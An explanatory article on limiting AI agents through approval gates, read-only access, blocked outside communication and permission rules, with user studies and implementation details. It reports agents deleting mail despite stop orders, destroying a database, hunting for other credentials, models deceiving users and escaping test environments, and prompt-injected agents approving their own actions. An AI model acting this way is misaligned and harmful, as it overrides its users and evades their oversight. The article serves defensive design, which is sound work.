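# Restricting what AI agents can do: human approval, read-only access and blocked external communication

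## What an agent's actions are and where they can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent can send emails, run commands, change files and pay bills itself, and can take many such actions in a row with nobody watching. Most of its usefulness comes from this ability, which is also why companies and individual users limit what their agents may do.

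AI agents are commonly limited in three ways. An agent may need a person's approval before it acts, have read-only access to some data, or have no means of contacting anyone outside the organisation it works for. Each limit interrupts an action at some point between the model choosing it and the action taking effect, and whether the limit holds depends a good deal on where that point is.

### One action from start to finish

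A small firm might use an agent as an office assistant that reads incoming mail in a shared mailbox, reconciles suppliers' invoices with payments in the firm's accounting program, and writes to its outside auditor. When the auditor asks for a copy of a supplier's March invoice, the agent finds it in the mailbox and then has to send it.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send the email itself. It produces a *tool call*, a request for software to do something, written in a fixed format that a program can read. This one specifies the operation (send an email), the auditor's address, a subject, a line or two of text and the attached invoice. The *harness*, an ordinary program around the model, receives the tool call and checks that it makes sense and that the harness's rules permit it. The harness then either refuses the call or passes it to the mail service, along with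 the login that the firm gave the assistant. The mail service checks the login, sends the message and reports back. The harness adds that report to the model's input, which the model uses to choose its next action.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside services to offer operations to a model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how the application that runs the agent requests a list of tools from a service, receives their names, descriptions and input formats, and later sends a call to whichever tool the model picks. So an agent can come across new tools in the middle of a task, and no central authority checks that a tool's description covers everything the tool does. But the arrangement also makes calls easy to check, because a program between the agent and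 the service receives each call before it has done anything that would need to be undone, and can forward it, hold it for a person to review or block it.

An agent can continue its task after a tool call is refused. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When an automatic check blocks an action, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The model's next attempt is a new tool call, which also has to get past the harness.

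### Four places to stop an action

If the firm decides that its assistant must never delete mail without asking, it can put that rule in the model's instructions, the harness, the operating system the agent runs on, or the mail account's permissions.

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to give it instructions in plain English, which the model usually follows. Instructions can also express wishes that would be very hard to program, such as not bothering the auditor with trivial questions. But an instruction is only part of the text the model reads, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

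Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, found this out in February 2026 when she used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation. Yue had asked the agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far bigger and triggered compaction. When a conversation exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, the software replaces the older part with a shorter version. By Yue's account, the shorter version left out her instruction.

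The agent started deleting. The screenshot shows it planning a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not already on a keep list. At 6:00 in the evening Yue asked what it was doing. Between 6:01 and 6:03 she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, but it carried on. She could not halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. She ended the episode by killing all the processes on that computer, according to a message of hers in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent then admitted that it had broken her rule, apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but the promise was only text, like the instruction it had already broken.

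Yan concludes that an instruction in natural language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late. Yue's rule and her orders to stop were both just text for the model to read. The same flaw was present in July 2025, when a coding agent destroyed a live database during a declared freeze on changes. According to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, the freeze was only a verbal instruction, and the agent had real credentials.

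A rule in the harness would have survived the compaction, because the harness keeps its rules outside the conversation. However often the model produces a delete call, the harness will hold or refuse it, but only if it sees and recognises the call. If the assistant can also run arbitrary commands, it can write a small script that deletes mail, and a rule about the "delete email" tool will never match. For this reason, Claude Code drops a user's blanket permissions for commands and scripts when it enters its automatic mode, though Anthropic's engineers concede that any list of such permissions will be incomplete. The rules must also stay out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit its own permission settings is in effect restricted only by instructions.

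The operating system works one level down. It controls which files a program can open and which network addresses it can contact, and it applies the same limits to a script as to a tool call. It can also end a program, which finally saved the rest of Yue's inbox. But it cannot judge what an action means. UT Austin's slides give the example of software that publishes students' marks, where the core of the operating system "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one". Similarly, if the firm's computer is allowed to contact the mail service, the connection will usually be encrypted, so the operating system cannot distinguish a request to read a message from a request to delete it.

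The mail service can distinguish deletions from other requests, so the account's permissions are the best place to enforce this rule. If the firm gives the assistant a login that can read and send but not delete, the service rejects every deletion, regardless of which program sends the request or which instructions the model fails to retain. This protection can fail if the agent obtains another login that allows deletion. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent that ran into a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Had it found one, it would have had that token's permissions.

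Three of the four places can still stop an action when the model ignores its instructions: the harness, the operating system and the outside account. Each can stop only the actions within its reach, and only if it was set up properly. For most purposes an instruction is still worth writing, because a model that follows it won't attempt actions that then have to be refused, but it should not be the only control on an agent's access to an inbox.

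### Why an agent would do something harmful

Anthropic's engineers list four causes. They have most experience of overeagerness, in which the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one case from the company's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, when the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Other agents in the log uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a database in live use. The engineers find this behaviour hard to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning and looks like sensible problem-solving taken one step too far. The firm's assistant would be overeager if it failed to match an invoice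 and wrote to the supplier demanding a corrected one, though nobody had asked it to write to suppliers.

In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has its facts wrong. It might take a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's work for its own. The assistant might delete an invoice as a duplicate when it was really for a second delivery at the same price. Mistakes and overeagerness are not always easy to tell apart. When one user told an agent to "cancel my job", the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name without knowing whose it was, which could count as either.

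In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page, a file or an email, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of its user. The attack exploits the last step of the loop, where whatever a tool returns goes into the same stream of text as the user's own requests. The model has to work out which sentences are instructions to follow and which are only material to read. The engineers give the example of a file containing a request to post a project's secret settings to a web address "for validation". Anyone who knows the small firm's email address can put text in front of its assistant. For example, an invoice could include a request, in white type, for last year's bank statements.

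The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. For example, an assistant might hide its errors from the auditor so that the firm keeps using it. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not currently see misalignment in practice, although the company tests every model it releases for it.

*Overreach* is any action beyond what the user asked for or would have authorised, whatever the cause. If an assistant emails bank statements to a stranger, the action looks the same from the outside whether the assistant was trying to be helpful, got confused, was following an attacker's note or was ignoring its instructions. Engineers can respond to all four causes by blocking the action. For example, a harness can refuse to send email to unknown addresses, whatever the model's reason for trying. The effect of better instructions does depend on the cause. A clearer request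 can prevent a misunderstanding or restrain an overeager agent, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who is also writing instructions, and a poorer one against a model that ignores them.

### How well current models stay within their task

Better models could in principle make many of these restrictions unnecessary. If an agent reliably did only what its user authorised, even when faced with prompt injection, a harness would have little to refuse. The developers' own tests in 2026 suggest that models are still some way from this.

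On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026, citing the Washington Post). The model also fell short in how it reported its work to the user. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that Jain described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. Users usually find out that an agent has exceeded its task by reading its report, so the problem is harder to notice when the agent also misdescribes what it did.

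The decision is more telling given how the previous model performed. GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month, and OpenAI reported that it was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, a large improvement that still left some. The improvement did not carry over to the next version, which was supposed to be a major step up in handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A firm that had removed its checks because of GPT-6 Astra's results would also have been relying on its successor to behave well.

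TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) collects disclosures from July and August 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. Several of these incidents happened during tests of hacking skill, so they can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would exceed its limits. They are better evidence of how well barriers hold than of why models get past them. An enforced limit is more reliable than a written instruction, but it can still fail. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and Moonshot's used an internet connection that the testers had left open by mistake.

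### What each restriction is for

An *approval gate* is a point at which the harness holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. It is mainly meant for irreversible actions that are fine in one case and disastrous in another, such as payments, deletions and emails to people outside the organization. For example, a firm's bookkeeper might notice that a familiar supplier's invoice has a new bank account number for no good reason, which no rule written in advance would detect. This protection depends on the bookkeeper reading each request carefully, and people who answer a long run of harmless requests tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue).

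*Read-only access* lets an agent see data but not create, change or delete it. This protects against loss and corruption, such as an emptied inbox, an overwritten ledger or an invoice deleted because it looked like a duplicate. The assistant can still compare invoices with payments, and the records stay intact even if it misunderstands a request or obeys a line that an attacker planted in an email. Read-only access does not keep data secret, because an agent that can read a bank statement can repeat it to anyone it is able to write to.

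Blocking outside communication is meant to prevent that leak, which security engineers call *exfiltration*. It means moving private data to a place where someone not entitled to it can read it, and an agent can do this without meaning any harm. One agent in Anthropic's log wanted help debugging a script and prepared to post it to an outside code-sharing site, where confidential code could have become public. A block also keeps an agent from making demands or promises to outsiders in its user's name. But an agent with no outside contact can still delete internal data. And the small firm can't block all outside communication, because its assistant's job includes writing to the auditor. It has to leave that one address open, and the assistant could still send something there that it shouldn't.

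## Sorting actions into allowed, forbidden and needing approval

An office assistant may make hundreds of tool calls in a day, most of them as harmless as opening a message. The firm would save little by having an agent if the bookkeeper had to approve every call, but with no approvals the assistant might pay a forged invoice. Most people who run agents therefore give the harness *standing rules*, permissions set in advance for all later actions of a given kind. Each rule allows those actions, requires a person's approval every time, or forbids them.

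### Which rule comes first

An action can match more than one rule, so the result depends on the order in which the harness checks the rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) gives the usual order. The harness first refuses any action that matches a deny rule, then runs any that matches an allow rule, and asks a person to approve the rest.

The system checks bans first so that a careless allow rule cannot cancel them. If the firm forbids deleting mail and somebody later allows "everything in the mail program", deletions stay forbidden. If no ban or allow rule applies, the system asks a person for approval, so a tool nobody thought of when writing the rules doesn't run by default.

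The order varies between products. Docker's agent also checks deny rules before allow rules, according to the software company's manual page *Permissions*, but a "safety mode" decides what happens to a call that matches neither. Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. This order matters if the firm allows email in general but wants to approve messages to strangers. If the harness checked allow rules first, the general permission would let a message to a stranger go out without approval, whereas checking ask rules first makes the harness wait for approval.

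Claude Code's order makes exceptions difficult, though. The first matching rule applies, however specific the others are, so a ban on all commands to Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless command that a narrower rule allows. The firm could not ban all payments except the rent, so it would have to leave payments out of the ban and accept being asked about them.

Programmers can also add checks, called hooks, which Claude Code runs before the rules. A hook can refuse a call. If it approves one, the deny and ask rules still apply, according to Anthropic's guide for developers, so a badly written hook cannot allow a forbidden call.

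### What makes an action need approval

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Neither property is enough alone. Nobody can recall a sent email, but a mistaken note to a colleague rarely matters. A wrong ledger entry might matter a great deal, but the bookkeeper can correct it if someone notices in time. A payment to a fraudster's account is both damaging and hard to reverse, so it is an obvious case for approval.

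Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run unattended, medium-risk actions run while the operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. A notice takes much less of the operator's attention than an approval request, but it only helps if the operator can still repair the damage after reading it.

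An action's effect on other people also matters. Yan labels each tool by whether it affects only the user's own files and accounts or also other people, money or the physical world. Unlike a messy folder, a rude message to a supplier affects someone outside the firm, so the firm cannot settle the matter alone.

The last common criterion is how sensitive the data is. Yan's labels mark tools that handle health, financial or location data, passwords and other credentials, or personal messages. Yan keeps this label separate from the type of action because a user may not want the agent to see a bank record, even though reading it changes nothing and would pass any test of reversibility.

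More detailed criteria are not always better. Huang and Zhou point out that coarse groups block safe actions, while very fine ones are a classification system the firm must constantly maintain.

### Who does the sorting

The simplest way to sort actions is to use a fixed list. Docker's software treats certain well-known commands as safe, such as one that lists the files in a folder. Anyone can read such a list and predict how it will sort an action, but it covers only the actions its writer thought of.

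Developers can also label tools. Docker's software treats a tool as safe if it is labeled read-only. This spares users from working out what a tool with a technical name does, but they have to trust whoever wrote the label.

Fixed labels work badly when one tool can do many things. Clicking a button in a web browser, for example, might open a menu or place an order. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files, and that combines labels with a model's judgement. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe", so a program called the action guard sends the proposed click and the task history to a second model, which outputs only a yes or no on whether a person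 should approve the click.

The second model's instructions cover most of the criteria above. The model has to consider whether the action could affect someone's safety or security, would be difficult to undo, touches privacy or data integrity, or affects outsiders. In the instructions' examples, submitting a form, making a purchase and typing sensitive information need approval, but an ordinary web search does not. If the model is unsure, it should have the harness ask for approval.

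Twelve people who each tried Magentic-UI for an hour disagreed about which actions should need approval. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Several wanted to approve payments, and two preferred to be asked more often than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third way to answer approval requests, besides yes and no.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks and traps on the standard version, including hidden instructions and fake software updates, and none worked. The action guard was only partly responsible. The agent also had to get approval for changed plans, and it ran in a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. Even when users approved a request to read a private key, the agent could not read it because the key was not in the sandbox. With the protections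 switched off, hidden instructions made the agent log in to its own web interface and approve its own actions.

A model can also label tools in advance. Yan built a program that has Claude Sonnet 5 label each tool from its name, description and input format. Yan tested it on 120 tools that three people had labelled independently, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. On the 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, the program's full set of action labels matched the human labels for 69% of tools, and it identified the main action for 90%. Across all 120 tools, the full set matched for 73%, compared with 43% for simple keyword matching.

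To find out how the errors would affect a user's rules, Yan simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring the model's low-confidence cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the wrongful stops to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the model had been confident about them. When Yan ran the model ten times on ten difficult tools, its action labels for five of them varied between runs.

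These results are for a hard set of tools with honest descriptions, but an attacker could write a misleading description. The program also gives each tool a single label, so it cannot distinguish a harmless use of a tool from a dangerous one. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. Any ban that must not fail still needs to be set in the account's own permissions.

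### When asking pays

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats the choice between acting, asking and doing nothing as a problem of expected utility, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. Acting is better than doing nothing once that probability passes a threshold, which depends on how much a wanted action helps and how much an unwanted one hurts. Horvitz also took into account the harm of bothering the user needlessly.

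The same reasoning works for an approval gate, with two extra terms for a reviewer who makes mistakes. For any action, let

- *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted,
- *L* the loss if an unwanted action runs,
- *B* the benefit if a wanted action runs,
- *d* the chance that the reviewer catches an unwanted action, so that 1 − *d* is the *miss rate*,
- *f* the chance that the reviewer refuses a wanted action, or the *false-alarm rate*, and
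- *c* the cost of asking.

If the harness runs the action without asking, the firm gains *B* when the action is wanted and loses *L* when it is not. The average result is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*. If the harness forbids the action, the firm gains and loses nothing. If it asks, the firm gets the benefit only when the reviewer allows a wanted action, suffers the loss only when the reviewer misses an unwanted one, and pays for the question either way:

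(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

Asking is better than running the action when this is larger than (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which simplifies to

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

The left side is the loss that the reviewer prevents, on average. The right side is the cost of the question plus the value of the good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Asking is better than forbidding when

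(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* > *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*

Suppose that one in a thousand of the payments the assistant proposes is unwanted (*p* = 0.001) and that a bad payment costs the firm $10,000. A good payment saves $20 of work, each question takes 50 cents of the bookkeeper's time, and the bookkeeper wrongly refuses 8% of good payments. Asking then costs an average of about $2.10 per request, which is the right side of the first inequality. A reviewer who catches 89% of bad payments prevents an average loss of $8.90 per request, so the firm should ask. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the prevented loss falls to $1.36, and the firm would do better to let the payments run without asking. Both catch rates come from a test in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), where 89% was the rate for the company's automated reviewer and 13.6% the rate for people.

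Even with the weak reviewer, asking for approval is better than forbidding payments altogether, by about $9 per request. But asking is the best of the three choices only if between about 1 in 650 and 1 in 480 payments are unwanted. If unwanted payments are rarer than that, allowing all payments is better, and if they are more common, forbidding all payments is better. With the good reviewer, asking is best over a far wider range, from about 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 62.

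All the figures except the catch rates are invented, and changing some of them could change the answer. A careless reviewer who approves nearly everything will also refuse few good payments. If *f* is below about 4%, asking for approval is slightly better than running the action without it, even with a catch rate of 13.6%. The calculation also treats each request separately, so it leaves out approval fatigue. The reviewer's chance of catching a forged invoice may also be lower than average, because the attacker designs it to look normal.

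Horvitz suggests that a program could instead do less when it is uncertain. When LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The firm's assistant could similarly prepare a payment without sending it.

### What existing systems let users decide

A firm that has decided which actions need its approval still needs software that will accept and enforce its rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems, nearly all from research papers, that let individual users set limits on their agents. They then tried out five commercial products.

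The 21 proposals differ widely in how users state their rules. Six accept plain English, such as "the assistant may write to our auditor about invoices". Five offer a fixed menu of choices, like the permission settings on a phone, and one of these also accepts English. Three use labels for private and public data, so that private data cannot go to a public destination. Two have a structured rule language, and another, AgentSpec, lets users write program code. The remaining five don't let users state rules and instead have a model predict them from the user's request and its context.

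The software then has to turn what the user wrote into a rule it can check. It can use a menu choice or a line of code as is, but a sentence in English usually goes through a model, which has to work out which addresses belong to the auditor and what counts as being about invoices. The model may get this wrong, and the user may never see its interpretation.

Twelve of the systems use deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code or the user decides whether a call is allowed. In others, a model judges each action or writes new checking code for each task, and a prompt injection can influence the judgment or the code. One system has no known enforcement mechanism and relies on the agent to comply.

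Michael and Roesner checked whether 21 systems demand little effort from users, state their rules in a mathematically precise form and enforce them deterministically. Many had one or two of these qualities, but none fully achieved all three. They think all three can be combined, since several systems already pair deterministic enforcement with one of the other two. None of the systems came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, a serious gap for a firm that might change its auditor.

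The commercial agents did better on later changes but worse on most other points. Michael and Roesner tested them in May and June 2026, using new accounts and simple tasks such as drafting an email. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser on a remote computer, they found no permissions to set, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking.

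The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Its log marked the request as not needing approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm until someone sends it, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no working way to decide each time. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw a session's access to a folder, and an old session still had that access when they reopened it. OpenAI was more open about Codex's automated reviewer, which users could switch on or off, though only for all tools at once.

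Michael and Roesner conclude that these products often make users choose between frequent approval requests and an automated reviewer that users can hardly see or control. The code is not public, so they could judge the products only from the outside. The defaults have also changed since then. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps would start with an automated reviewer for individual subscribers and teams.

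### Why people's own rules blocked less overreach

Yan's main experiment, in August 2026, tested whether ordinary users could protect themselves with a few standing rules in plain language. The 113 participants were in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. They all supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans.

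The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, ranging from making a phone call to confirm the flight to reading the user's private messages.

One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, an automated reviewer allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first set standing rules by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran without a request for approval.

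The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach, people with the automated reviewer 54%, and people with standing rules 40%. After statistical adjustment, the rules were 20.1 percentage points worse than deciding on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They were also 14.5 points worse than the automated reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Completion of the necessary actions stayed high in all three groups.

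The rules reduced requests per person from 18 to about 11. But setting them up took time, and the overall saving of roughly 13 seconds was too uncertain to count as a real difference.

The rules blocked so little because most of them decided nothing. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 came back to the participants as requests, and they approved 133. People who had set rules were more likely to approve each of the seven actions than people in the other groups:

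| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules set to "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
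| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column makes the other two look slightly better than they should, because it leaves out people who had chosen "never", who were probably the most cautious. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of the overreaching actions ran in the standing-rules group, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action. Yan's data do not show why. Perhaps people who had just written rules assumed that any request their rules didn't block was acceptable.

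Choosing "ask" was reasonable in some cases. The spending rule covered both the ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had mentioned, so only "ask" made it possible to approve the ride and refuse the pass. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach, since neither action in that category was justified by the user's request. Yet 23 of the 35 participants, not knowing what requests were coming, chose "ask" there too. Those 23 approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

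Some also changed their minds. Before the simulation, participants had said what they would want in eight situations, including several of the overreach actions. When an "ask" rule later prompted them about an action they had answered "never" to, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases.

Sorting the actions correctly did not solve the problem either. The automated reviewer had flagged every case of overreach, but people approved nearly half of them. Participants in all three groups still felt they had a high degree of control.

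The study counted anything beyond the assigned task as overreach, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake. Someone might be happy for an assistant to check on a flight, for example. The accounts and money were imaginary, which gave people little reason to be careful, and the session took about eleven minutes, which left little time to learn from bad rules. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. The result was similar without them, but only 16 people then remained in the group.

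Yan suggests making "ask" less of a default. Before users choose a rule, the software could show them examples of the requests that the rule would send them for approval. It could also propose narrower rules based on patterns in their decisions. For instance, if the bookkeeper approves every message to the auditor, the software could offer to allow messages to that address and still require approval for new ones.

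### How allow rules grow broader

Programmers' standing rules tend to allow more actions over time. Someone who tires of approving the same command can tell Claude Code not to ask again. Permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) then lasts permanently for that command in that project, according to Anthropic's documentation. Permission to edit files ends with the session.

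Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written at least one rule allowing shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent of users allowed any command. Another 43% allowed every command that starts a general programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a script can do whatever a command can.

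Anthropic published these figures to support making its automated reviewer the default. They describe all users at one point in time, so they don't show how any one person's rules changed, but they do suggest that many users had given up on deciding case by case. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Claude Code drops the broadest allow rules while the automated reviewer is on, but they stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

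## How an approval gate works, from request to execution

A rule set to "ask" requires only that a person answer the request. The harness still has to stop the action, show the person what it is, wait for a decision, and then run exactly what the person agreed to. Suppose the small firm has such a rule for payments, and its assistant tries to pay a supplier $1,840.

### Holding the call and saving the agent's place

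When the assistant produces the payment call, the harness records it as pending instead of sending it to the bank. In OpenAI's agent software, the paused run then returns a list of the calls that need a decision, along with a saved state from which the same run can later continue, according to the company's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*.

The saved state lets the bookkeeper answer Friday's request on Monday. The developer's program can write the state to a database, shut down, and load it again once the bookkeeper answers. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes approvals that can wait for months without keeping an agent running. Because the agent's own software may change during such a long wait, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* recommends storing a version marker with the state so that matching code can load it.

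Pausing is harder when the agent has written a short program that makes several calls in a row. Cloudflare's software stops the program at the call that needs approval and later runs it again from the start. It supplies the recorded results of calls that already finished instead of repeating them. If the program had emailed two suppliers before it reached the payment, they would not get a second email.

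### What the request has to show

The bookkeeper can judge only what is on the screen, so the request should show the call's actual arguments, which are the payee, the account number and the amount. A description from the agent, such as "Pay the March invoice", is much easier to read, but it is also text generated by the model and may not match the call.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of eight people supervising commercial agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. The agents' most frequent error was a mismatch between what they reported doing and what they did. In one case the activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed 9 July selected. These errors occurred without an attack, but an attacker could use prompt injection to make the description wrong on purpose.

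When Claude Code asks for approval, it shows both a description, such as "Run the test suite", and the command that will run. Seeing the command helps if the person can read commands.

Even exact arguments can leave out important information, such as the contents of a named file. In UT Austin's slides, the person therefore approves a fuller record, called an intent. For a make-up quiz, it lists the student, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and conditions that must still hold, such as that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds the data sources, the likely consequences and the agent's reasoning. Because all this is too much for a notification, AWS recommends storing it where the reviewer can open it, with the main points highlighted. The agent's reasoning has the same weakness as its description,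 so a reviewer should not treat it as proof.

The code that builds the request can also introduce errors. Cloudflare's sample program for expense claims sets the headline amount on the approval card to zero, with a comment that the real figure would come from elsewhere. If a developer copied the sample unchanged, reviewers would see "$0" above a line of text with the true amount.

### Who answers, and what happens if nobody does

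In the small firm, the request goes to the bookkeeper. In a larger organisation, the reviewer may have no access to the agent. AWS describes a separate approval application that holds the credentials for releasing the action. UT Austin recommends that two people approve irreversible actions such as deleting data. When an action needs several approvals, Cloudflare's sample code rejects a second approval from the same person.

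The agent must not be able to reach the approval screen, or it could approve its own actions, as Magentic-UI did when its protections were off.

If nobody answers a request, the harness can keep waiting. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes this behavior for agents that run on the company's servers, where the session pauses indefinitely. Waiting is safe, but it stalls the work. Cloudflare's expense sample sends a reminder after four hours, passes the request to a manager after 24, and stops with an error after seven days. AWS recommends a time limit followed by a safe fallback, usually blocking the action, and OpenAI gives similar advice for agents that do security work.

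Under the rule in UT Austin's slides, an operator's absence never counts as permission. Real emergencies can go through a separate route, with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards. Blocking a payment until someone responds can lead to a late fee, but if silence counted as approval, an attacker could get a forged invoice paid by sending it when no operator was around, such as on a Friday night.

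The agent doesn't always have to stop while it waits. *Human-in-the-loop*, by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, gives the example of a model that asks in one turn to read data, write a file and change a database. In the mode LangChain recommends for new agents, the read runs at once, and the other two requests each wait for their own answer. This saves time, but it also means things can change while a request is pending. The assistant might receive a corrected invoice while the bookkeeper is still reviewing the payment for the old one.

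### Running exactly what the person approved

If the bookkeeper approved only the goal, "pay the supplier", the assistant could still change the amount or the account number afterwards. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one that runs.

UT Austin's slides show how to tie an approval to one exact action. The harness computes a *digest* of the complete request, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if even one character changes. The approval consists of

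- the digest,
- the identity of the person who approved,
- the time of approval and an expiry time 15 minutes later, and
- a random number that works only once.

Just before the payment, the harness computes the digest again. It stops if the digest has changed, if more than 15 minutes have passed since the bookkeeper's answer, or if an earlier payment has already used the number. Changing the account number therefore requires a new approval, and one approval can't be used to pay the same invoice twice. The 15-minute limit doesn't restrict how long the request can wait for an answer.

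The digest covers only what is in the request, but things outside the request can change before the action runs. Someone else at the firm may have paid the invoice, or a mailing list may have gained a member. So the harness also checks that the recipients, the attached file and the other conditions are still as the person saw them. If anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's software ties each approval to the ID of a single call, so approving one payment does not approve the next. But a file that the call mentions could still change after approval, so UT Austin's version also includes a fingerprint of the file's contents.

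Even a correct answer can have no effect when the agent resumes. LangChain lets developers write a rule that decides from a tool call's arguments whether the call needs approval, and its software runs that rule again after the person answers. If the result is different the second time, the tool can run even if the person refused. For example, a developer might require approval only for payments outside office hours. The agent requests approval for a payment at seven in the evening, and the bookkeeper refuses at nine the next morning. By then the rule no longer requires approval, so the payment goes out. LangChain tells developers that the rule must return the same result both times.

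LangChain's documentation also describes how one action can run twice. When a person answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run even though their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools again.

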